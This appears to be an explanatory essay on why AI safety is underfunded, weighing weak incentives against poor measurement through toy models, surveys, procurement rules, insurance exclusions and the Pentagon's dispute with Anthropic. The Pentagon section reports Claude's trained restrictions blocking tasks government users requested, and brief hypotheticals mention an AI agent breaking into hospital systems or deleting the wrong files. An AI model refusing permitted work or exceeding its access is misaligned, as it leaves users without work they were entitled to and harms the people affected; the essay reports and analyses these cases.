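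Auditing can also do more harm than good. Bova and colleagues give an example for large language models in which the risk of disaster averages 50% and skipping precautions makes development four times as fast. If companies bear all the losses from a disaster, auditing mostly slows down work that society would want to go ahead. The case for auditing is much stronger when outsiders could suffer large losses.

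### A model with both gaps

A small calculation shows how weak incentives and weak methods combine. Suppose a firm faces a possible loss of $100 billion. If it spends s billion dollars on safety, the probability of the loss is 0.1e^(−as), where a measures how effective safety work is. The firm bears a fraction α of the loss, which corresponds to k in the first section. Its total expected cost, in billions of dollars, is

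s + α · 100 · 0.1e^(−as) = s + 10αe^(−as).

The firm should keep spending until another dollar saves it exactly one dollar:

10aαe^(−as) = 1, so s = ln(10aα)/a.

If the formula gives a negative number, the firm spends nothing, because even the first dollar spent would save it less than a dollar. The best amount for society is what the firm would spend if α were 1.

| Effectiveness (a) | Firm's share of the loss (α) | Firm spends | Best for society | Remaining risk |
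|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2.30 billion | $2.30 billion | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | $0.69 billion | $2.30 billion | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | $3.22 billion | $3.22 billion | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $0 | $3.22 billion | 10% |

Less effective methods can increase spending. When the firm bears the whole loss, halving the methods' effectiveness, a, raises its budget from $2.30 billion to $3.22 billion, because much of the danger remains and further work is still worth buying. A large safety budget may therefore be a sign of poor methods. Once a falls below 0.27, however, further declines shrink the budget, which reaches zero at a = 0.1.

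Weak incentives and weak methods can also combine to stop spending altogether, even when neither would do so alone. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss still spends $0.69 billion if its methods are good, and a firm with weak methods spends $3.22 billion if it bears the whole loss. If a firm has weak methods and bears only a fifth of the loss, its first dollar prevents $5 of expected loss but saves the firm only $1, so it has no reason to start spending, even though $3.22 billion would be the best amount for society.

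The measurement explanation is about what managers know, so *a* must represent their estimate. If the true value is 1 but they believe it is 0.5, a firm that bears the whole loss will spend too much, while one that bears a fifth of it will spend nothing.

Now suppose the managers think a is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With α = 0.2, the firm again spends nothing. A test could reveal the true value. If it showed that the methods work, the firm would spend $0.69 billion and halve the risk, which would prevent $5 billion of expected loss. After subtracting the spending, society would gain $4.31 billion and the firm $0.31 billion. Since there is a 50% chance of this result, the test is worth $2.15 billion to society and $0.15 billion to the firm. If the test cost $500 million, the firm would refuse to pay for it, and its managers could truthfully say that nobody knew whether safety work was effective.

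### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations still lead to different expectations about what companies, insurers and customers do.

| Evidence | If incentives are the main problem | If measurement is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well-measured harms to third parties | Developers neglect them until somebody makes them pay | Developers deal with them about as well as with harms to customers |
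| A good new test, with liability unchanged | Developers learn more but change little, unless customers are at risk | Developers soon move money to the work that the test supports |
| Safety budgets and proposals | Teams use all their money, and managers reject promising proposals as unprofitable | Money goes unspent, or reviewers cannot agree which proposals are promising |
| Insurers | They offer cover at prices that reflect safety, but developers buy little because they do not expect to pay for the harm | Developers want cover, but insurers refuse, add exclusions or charge safe and unsafe firms alike |
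| Buyers | They can identify the safer product but will not pay more to protect others | They ask for evidence and pay more once they can trust it |

Third-party harms that investigators can already count provide one of the clearest tests of the two explanations, because poor measurement cannot easily explain why a developer neglects them. But the developer may have done all the cheap work and found the rest too expensive, so a researcher would need to know what the remaining repairs would cost as well as how many people were harmed.

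If a developer changes its spending after seeing a new test's results privately, ignorance was probably part of the problem. If it does so only after the results are published, the more likely reason is that customers, courts or journalists can now respond. Publishing the results can raise α without any change in the law, since it gives victims evidence that the developer knew about a danger.

Unspent money is weaker evidence than it looks, since a safety team may leave its budget unused because it cannot hire enough people. A manager may also call a proposal uncertain because that sounds better than unprofitable. It would help to compare how the same managers treat safety and capabilities projects with similar odds of success. If they fund only the capabilities projects, uncertainty alone cannot explain their choices.

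Insurers may also refuse cover for reasons largely unrelated to poor measurement. Tomei and colleagues point out that many companies build on the same AI models, so a single fault could spread across industries. An insurer might understand that risk well and still be unable to pay all the claims at once. If insurers dropped their AI exclusions when better loss data appeared, that would support the measurement explanation more strongly than the exclusions alone do.

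If fixing one problem raises safety spending, the other problem may still have been present. In the model's worst case, with a = 0.5 and α = 0.2, making the firm bear the whole loss raises its spending from zero to $3.22 billion. Doubling the effectiveness of its methods instead raises spending to $0.69 billion. A researcher who saw only one of these changes could wrongly attribute the underfunding to a single cause.

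### Incidents change knowledge and incentives together

The most obvious test, seeing what companies do after something goes wrong, may not separate the two explanations, because an accident can change both what a company knows about the risks and its incentives to reduce them. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Its developer learns that such failures are more likely than it thought, and its engineers get a real example to test fixes on. In the same week, patients may sue, customers may threaten to leave and politicians may start to draft a law. If the developer then doubles its safety budget, either explanation could account for the increase.

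In the model, the firm's spending depends on the probability of the loss multiplied by the share it expects to pay. With a = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the firm spends nothing. It will spend $1.39 billion if an incident doubles its estimate of the initial probability from 10% to 20%. The firm will spend the same amount if the incident instead doubles α to 0.4, so nobody could tell from the budget which change had happened.

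Researchers would learn more from events that change either what developers know or the incentives they face, but not both. For example, a company might discover a serious fault before customers or regulators hear of it, or a court might extend liability for a harm that everyone already understood. Researchers could also compare developers that learn of the same incident but face different liability laws, although publicity and customer pressure often cross borders.

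The timing of a company's response can also help separate the two explanations. If the company repairs a fault before anyone outside knows about it, that suggests new knowledge prompted the repair. Waiting for a lawsuit before making the repair suggests that incentives did, unless the engineers needed that time to find one that worked.

### Whether outside safety work displaces company work

Charities and governments may pay for safety work that a developer would have done anyway. In the model above, suppose outsiders provide x billion dollars of work that is as effective as the firm's own. The firm still wants the same total, so it spends

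ln(10aα)/a − x,

or nothing if this is negative. With a = 1 and α = 0.2, it would have spent $0.69 billion by itself. An outside programme worth $1 billion replaces all of that and adds only $0.31 billion to the total. With a = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the firm was going to spend nothing, so the whole $1 billion is additional.

Displacement is therefore greatest for work that protects a developer's sales, such as making a chatbot less likely to insult customers. Outside research that makes methods more effective can instead increase company spending. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 leads the firm with α = 0.2 to start spending, and the risk falls from 10% to 5%.

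A developer can also respond to outside safety work by taking more risks. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this response from crowding out, in which the developer cuts its own safety work.

The essay considers a lab that relies entirely on outsiders for safety work, S, and chooses how far to push capabilities, C. Let the probability of avoiding catastrophe be e^(−C/S), and let k now stand for the value to the lab of a world without its AI, where a catastrophe counts as zero. The lab maximises

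(C + k)e^(−C/S),

which leads it to choose C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. If k = 0, the chance of survival is always about 37%, because the lab uses every improvement in safety to push capabilities further. If k = 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 reduces the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. The lab would have been more cautious if its AI had seemed more dangerous.

This result depends on the lab always gaining from more capabilities. If it gains nothing from raising C above 3, then doubling safety work again, from 4 to 8, increases the chance of survival to 69%. Aviation followed a similar path. Early safety improvements led many more people to fly, which led to more crashes. But passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying, and later improvements made each flight much safer.

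GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from an AI governance research organisation, lets users explore whether a safety breakthrough known to every company would lead to safer AI. A developer might use such a breakthrough to release a more powerful model at the old level of risk, and competition could give it more reason to do this. Its safety budget could stay the same, so an outsider would have to look at what it released, and how soon, to notice the change.

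## Whether customers and governments pay for safety

If customers paid more for safer models, developers would have a reason to invest in safety without any new law. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies all run their booking chatbots on one provider's AI model. The agencies bear the cost of the chatbots' mistakes, so they will pay more for an AI model that makes fewer. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though it bears none of that cost itself.

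### How safety gets into the price

The provider first decides how much safety training to do, n, and then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency chooses how much further training to do with its own data, k. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive accidents are, and β is how quickly training prevents them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

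An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so the agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. If there are five agencies with β = 1, and their holidays are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency wants 53% more training than that. This is still about 3% less than would be best for the market once travellers' gains from cheaper holidays are included.

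The provider, by contrast, has to share the gain from its training with the agencies. When they split the gain equally and ρ is 0.5, a provider that charges a flat subscription on top of its running costs does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. A provider that charges by the amount of text processed does about 18%, because a higher price per word also makes the agencies use the model less.

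The provider's underinvestment doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies also do some training, they make up the shortfall and reach the same total amount of training. But this is wasteful, because five agencies pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe only if the best level of provider training would have been more than the agencies want for themselves.

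Tsoy assumes that all the agencies have the same costs, which makes the provider's decision solvable with a formula. Real buyers' costs differ. A hospital may lose a great deal from one wrong answer and a travel agency very little, and the model cannot show which of them a provider would train for. Tsoy reports that the provider behaves broadly similarly without the assumption, but warns that the results may not hold in industries whose firms differ greatly.

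Only harms that cost the buyer money can affect the price, so none of the agencies will pay the provider to stop criminals from writing scam emails with the same AI model. Fining the agencies for harm to outsiders would raise b and make the price reflect that harm. The economic model does not cover catastrophes or buyers who cannot tell how safe an AI model is.

### What companies say holds them back

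The best survey evidence on demand comes from business leaders who use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey, done with the consultancy McKinsey, about responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. The survey reached several regions and industries, but not China. About 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, according to stateofai.pages.dev's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem*.

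Survey respondents could name several main obstacles to putting responsible AI measures into practice. Knowledge and training gaps were the most common answer (59%, up from 51% a year earlier), followed by a lack of resources or budget (48%), regulatory uncertainty (41%) and technical limitations (38%, up from 32%). Only 14% named a lack of support from executives.

More companies lacked knowledge than money, but this may simply mean that nobody has trained the staff. A company that cared more about safety could pay for the training, so these answers may favour the measurement explanation less than they seem to. Technical limitations fit that explanation better, but fewer companies named them than named budgets. The 14% is also weak evidence that executives care, because business leaders answered the survey and may not have seen themselves as the obstacle.

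What companies do about particular risks is more revealing:

| Risk from AI | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% |

Companies do the most to address AI risks that would hurt them directly, such as inaccurate answers that spoil their own work. They do less about risks such as political instability, where the harm is spread over a whole country. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern, but some companies may also be right to think that their own use of AI doesn't add to the wider risks. For example, a shop that uses AI to write product descriptions may have no reason to address threats to national security.

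At least 15% of the companies considered unintended actions relevant but were not actively reducing them. This is harder to explain by incentives alone, because a company whose AI agent deletes the wrong files bears much of the loss. Some of these companies may not know what would help.

The survey also found some unmet demand for safety. 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to using AI agents at full scale, while 34% named budgets. A developer that could prove its agents were safe might therefore sell many more of them. Companies' own spending is modest, however. Among companies with at least $30 billion in annual revenue, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. $25 million is less than 0.1% of $30 billion.

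### What people would pay

People can say in a survey that they care about safety without giving anything up for it. Experiments that make them trade safety against price provide better evidence, but few researchers have run one on AI. The closest is *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), in which König, Wurster and Siewert had more than 1,000 people in Germany choose between personal AI assistants that differed in features and price.

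The participants put some value on an assistant that could explain itself, but a small increase in cost cancelled it out. They hardly cared how much energy the assistant used. Energy use is a useful comparison for safety because most of the environmental damage falls on other people. The experiment told participants how efficient each assistant was, and they still would not pay much to protect others, as the incentive explanation predicts.

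The choices were hypothetical, and the study predates ChatGPT. People may also care more about whether an AI could help someone make a weapon than about how much electricity it uses. A better experiment would offer businesses two real models and vary the price of each. The models would have verified differences in safety, some that mattered to the business and some that mattered only to outsiders. The incentive explanation would gain support if buyers paid only for the differences that mattered to their own business.

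### Safety as a selling point

Customers who want a safer model have little published information to help them choose. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported scores on the same tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For nine responsible AI benchmarks, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two.

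Developers test safety internally, and Stanford HAI gives a reason that partly excuses the gaps in what they publish. Whether a model is fair depends on what it is used for, so a fairness score that suits a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic. But resistance to jailbreaks means much the same thing for every buyer, and developers still differ in whether and how they report it, so a lack of tests doesn't explain these differences well. If customers often chose models for their resistance to jailbreaks, a developer with a good score would have a strong reason to publish it.

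Anthropic has built much of its public reputation on safety, so its experience is the closest thing to a market test. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for cynics who think the company frightens people in order to sell its models. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, partly because it was so good at cybersecurity. Two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Customers also learn from a warning like this that the model is very capable. If sales rise afterwards, nobody can say how much of the increase the safeguards caused.

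Anthropic had to disclose risks to investors in its filing to sell shares, and some of them come from its position on safety. The company warned that its views could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also said its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every plausible danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show that sales have fallen.

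Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic's S-1 filing played down how much the company was willing to give up for safety. He saw this as part of an effort to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, Anthropic did not expect costly precautions to appeal to investors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz still considered this a weak quarter by the company's standards, and blamed how its models compared with rivals' in practical use. Customers seem to have responded to how well the models worked, but total revenue is not enough to tell whether safety gained or lost any sales.

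### What governments ask sellers to prove

Governments have more reason than private companies to pay for safety because an unsafe model might harm their citizens. They also buy enough to influence what developers offer. Yet the main purchasing rules in the United States, the EU and the UK mostly require sellers to supply documents, and none sets a general minimum level of safety.

The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025 on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. The stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" systems, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards, and contracts must give the agency what it needs to do so. The agency chooses the test. If it cannot see inside the model, it can ask the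 model questions and study the answers. The purchasing memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Under a further memorandum, from December 2025, agencies must require large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It follows an executive order against what the president called "woke AI". Sellers provide documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. Under the executive order, a seller that loses its contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for its system's removal. There is no generally accepted test of ideological neutrality.

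The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, proposed a contract clause in March 2026 that would require sellers to allow any lawful government use of their AI. A developer that set its own limits on dangerous uses could then lose business. The agency's prices are also a poor guide to what the government would pay for safety, because in August 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year.

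The EU's AI Act goes furthest on paper. Sellers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will have to show that they manage risks and keep technical records, and that their systems are suitably accurate and robust. European standards bodies were supposed to specify what this meant in practice, but their work ran late. Partly for that reason, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Public buyers can meanwhile use voluntary model contract clauses, which procurement specialists drafted with the Commission's support, but each buyer has to fill in the level of accuracy it wants.

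The UK asks for less. Its procurement guidance on AI suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bid or will use it to deliver the service. The answers are for information only, so bidders cannot lose marks for them. Central government departments must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in important decisions, for which they need information from suppliers. Each record describes the tool and its risks, but the tool does not have to pass a test.

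In a scored tender, a safer model can lose because the buyer has no good test of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer awards up to 40 points for price and up to 5 for safety. The supplier of the safer model charges 5% more than its rival and loses about 1.9 points for it. If the bids are otherwise equal and a good test gives the safer model 5 points for safety and its rival 3, the safer model wins. If the evaluators cannot tell the models apart and give both 4 points, the cheaper one wins, even though the buyer cares just as much about safety.

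### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of an AI developer losing government business over its safety policies is that of Anthropic, which the Pentagon considered too restrictive. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

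Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

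President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's refusal, and said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

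The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a tool that its maker might disable. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had blocked tasks requested by government users more than once, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon also pointed to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about that use, and a senior official wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

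Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. The first point did not persuade the court, which reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour afresh in each version and that the department could not be expected to keep using an old one.

Anthropic challenged two separate designations, made under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

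- On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the first. The judge found that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second by two votes to one, under a purchasing security law from 2018. The majority held that a supplier can create a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and not for its views on AI regulation.

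Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress had meant the 2018 law for deliberate and deceptive sabotage, whereas Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors. The court had still not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

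The designation affects a developer's incentives more than the lost contract does. Even the full $200 million would be only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. But the 2018 law also lets an agency bar its contractors from using the excluded product in their work for the agency, so a developer that insists on limits could lose sales to many other companies. If the ruling stands, the safest commercial choice for a government supplier is to impose fewer restrictions that a future Secretary might dislike.

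The case is weaker evidence about safety in general. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding how the military could use a product. It might still pay extra for a model that made fewer mistakes or was harder for an enemy to manipulate. Its complaint was partly about reliability, because it could not predict when Claude would refuse a task.

Better measurement might have narrowed that part of the disagreement. The department could have tried Claude on a large sample of the tasks it had in mind and counted the refusals. The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the court accepted that Hegseth could choose a complete exclusion to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use. The department would also have had to repeat the test for each new version of Claude, and the results could not have settled who should decide whether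 to use AI for surveillance.

### Do buyers not care, or have they nothing to cite?

The US government wanted ideologically neutral models, so it wrote that requirement into its purchasing policy without waiting for an accepted way to measure neutrality. It could have done the same for resistance to jailbreaks or refusal to help with weapons, which researchers find easier to test. Its choice to start with neutrality suggests that governments ask for little safety partly because of their priorities, and not only because they lack tests.

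The delay in Europe instead suggests that measurement is missing. EU lawmakers had already passed a law with demanding safety requirements, and the lack of standards was one of the main reasons for delaying those requirements. Companies that found the rules expensive also lobbied for more time, so the missing standards may have been an excuse as well as a real obstacle.

The same governments do require proof of computer security, where they have standards to cite. Cloud services that handle US federal data, including AI chatbots, generally need authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks them against a detailed list of security controls. The UK requires many suppliers that handle personal data to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. Officials can write such a requirement into a contract and reject bidders that don't meet it. However, both schemes mainly protect the government's own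 systems and the data it is responsible for. Governments will therefore demand proof when they could be the victim, but it is unclear whether they would do so when the harm would fall on outsiders.

A buyer can also pay for the missing test, as the US defence department did in the 1980s when it wrote its own criteria for secure computers. Some material for an AI version already exists. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, rated several frontier models "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, so those ratings would not help a buyer much in choosing between them. Stanford HAI reports that every model the benchmark's testers tried did worse under deliberate attack. Purchasing officers could use the results of such attacks to compare models, at least on misuse by ordinary criminals. If governments start to give marks for these results as the tests mature, the lack of a test was probably holding them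 back, but that explanation will be less plausible if they keep asking only for documents.

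## What insurance markets show

An insurer that covers an AI model's accidents has to estimate how dangerous the model is to set a premium, and it loses money if the premium is too low. Insurers therefore have an unusually strong reason to measure safety, whereas a government can buy a model without assessing its danger. Premiums can also give insurers' customers a reason to invest in safety.

### How insurance can make a company safer or less safe

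An insurer can charge careful customers less, turn away those who lack basic precautions, inspect the rest and make each customer pay the first part of any loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Insurers can also set standards for everyone. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896. State and local governments have turned many of its model codes into law.

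But insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and that a $4 million precaution would halve that chance. An insurer that only broke even would charge $20 million a year for full cover, or $10 million if it knew the company had taken the precaution.

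| The company's situation | What the precaution saves it | Does it pay the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, worth $3 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, worth $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Fully insured, and the insurer can check the precaution | $10 million | Yes |
| Fully insured, but the insurer cannot check it | Nothing | No |

Insurance makes the smaller company safer if the insurer can check the precaution, but makes the larger company less safe if the insurer can't. However, the smaller company would buy cover only if a law required it. Cover and precaution together would cost it $14 million a year, while its expected loss without them is only $5 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

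An insurer also cares only about the claims it might have to pay. It can reduce these by preventing harm or by helping customers win in court, for example by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. Trout therefore expects insurance to work best where liability is clear and strict, because legal manoeuvres achieve less there.

### What insurers need

To set a price, an insurer needs to know roughly how often losses happen and how large they are. It also needs losses that don't all happen at once, a worst case it can afford, and customers who could lose enough to want cover. The actuary Baruch Berliner published the industry's standard list of nine such criteria in 1982. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it passed one, raised problems with five and failed three. Two of the failures were the size of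 the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in its summary but as average loss in its analysis.

To show how much losses vary, CSIS lists the C$812 Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false advice, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are very different kinds of loss, so the range alone proves little. Car insurers also cover very different losses, from scratched doors to fatal crashes, and can set a price because they have enough claims of each kind.

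Some of the missing data is ordinary information that insurers have not asked for. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI, and collected little data about it when they sold a policy. Insurers could fill part of that gap with a questionnaire, without any advance in testing AI.

Many customers can also have losses at the same time, a separate problem that better measurement would not solve. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million if an AI model fails, and knows that each policy has exactly a 1% chance of a claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $140 million. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the expected cost is still $100 million,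 but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The worst case may also be too large for private insurers even if it affects only one customer. Trout estimates that a single company can insure itself for at most about $20 billion. Governments have promised to help cover larger losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism.

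The US terrorism programme also suggests a way to estimate losses that have never happened. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a given scenario, such as a cyberattack that takes down several cloud-computing platforms. The essay proposes a similar exercise for AI. This would help insurers judge how much money to hold, but they would still not know how likely the disaster was or how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk.

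### The exclusions of January 2026

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from an insurance policy's coverage. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to the liability policies that cover businesses when they injure other people or damage their property.

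| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. All three forms are optional, and an insurer can add one to only some customers' policies. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", the forms define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses. This definition covers nearly every chatbot and coding agent.

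The forms do not distinguish careful users of AI from careless ones. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of an employer that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributes to a worker's injury, CG 40 47 may let the insurer refuse the claim simply because AI was involved.

It is hard to tell how many policies now contain these clauses. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers had adopted them when he spoke to Insurance Journal in July for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

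Rosanes reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year, or about 48 per state. These are filings with regulators, not policies, and one insurer may have a record in every state. A filing only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has filed for one but says it has no current plans to use it.

W. R. Berkley went further than the ISO forms, with an exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover because of a false accusation.

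Competition may limit how widely insurers use such clauses. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). That leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about coverage after a loss.

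Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading by November, but most customers had not checked their policies. An exclusion could lead a business to use AI more carefully, since it would have to pay for any accident itself, but only if the business knows about the exclusion.

The exclusions are also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because insurers are reacting mainly to ordinary lawsuits. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

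### The cover on offer

Specialist insurers have started to sell the AI cover that standard policies may exclude. They include the start-ups Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and established firms such as Munich Re. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. CSIS reports that specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

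Some of these insurers look closely at what they insure. Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley requires customers to explain how they govern their use of AI before it will cover them. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents.

Testudo, by contrast, said before its launch that it would cover false statements, copyright claims, injuries and other harm from AI output without "invasive, time-consuming audits". It would insure businesses that used another company's AI, but not AI developers or businesses that customised a model. Cost may explain the lack of audits. If a policy brings in $40,000 a year, a $50,000 audit isn't worth doing, however well it measures safety.

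In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six large markets, more than 90% said they wanted AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But the survey didn't measure sales, and the respondents wanted protection for their own companies rather than for outsiders.

### What frontier developers have bought

Frontier developers can insure only a small part of what they might owe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, though Semafor noted that the report contained conflicting figures. Even the highest figure would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, which Anthropic paid partly from its own funds. Kalinich said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

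Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a severe AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that a single insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. A lack of expertise would fit the measurement explanation, but insurers could lack capacity even for a risk they understood well. The filing also disclosed rising costs for directors' insurance and promises to cover certain losses for others without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

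A rich developer may not need much insurance. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover. It had also committed about $800 billion to future compute, so not all of that money would be available for victims. Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover its own risks. If a captive keeps all the risk, no outside insurer has a reason to check the company's safety.

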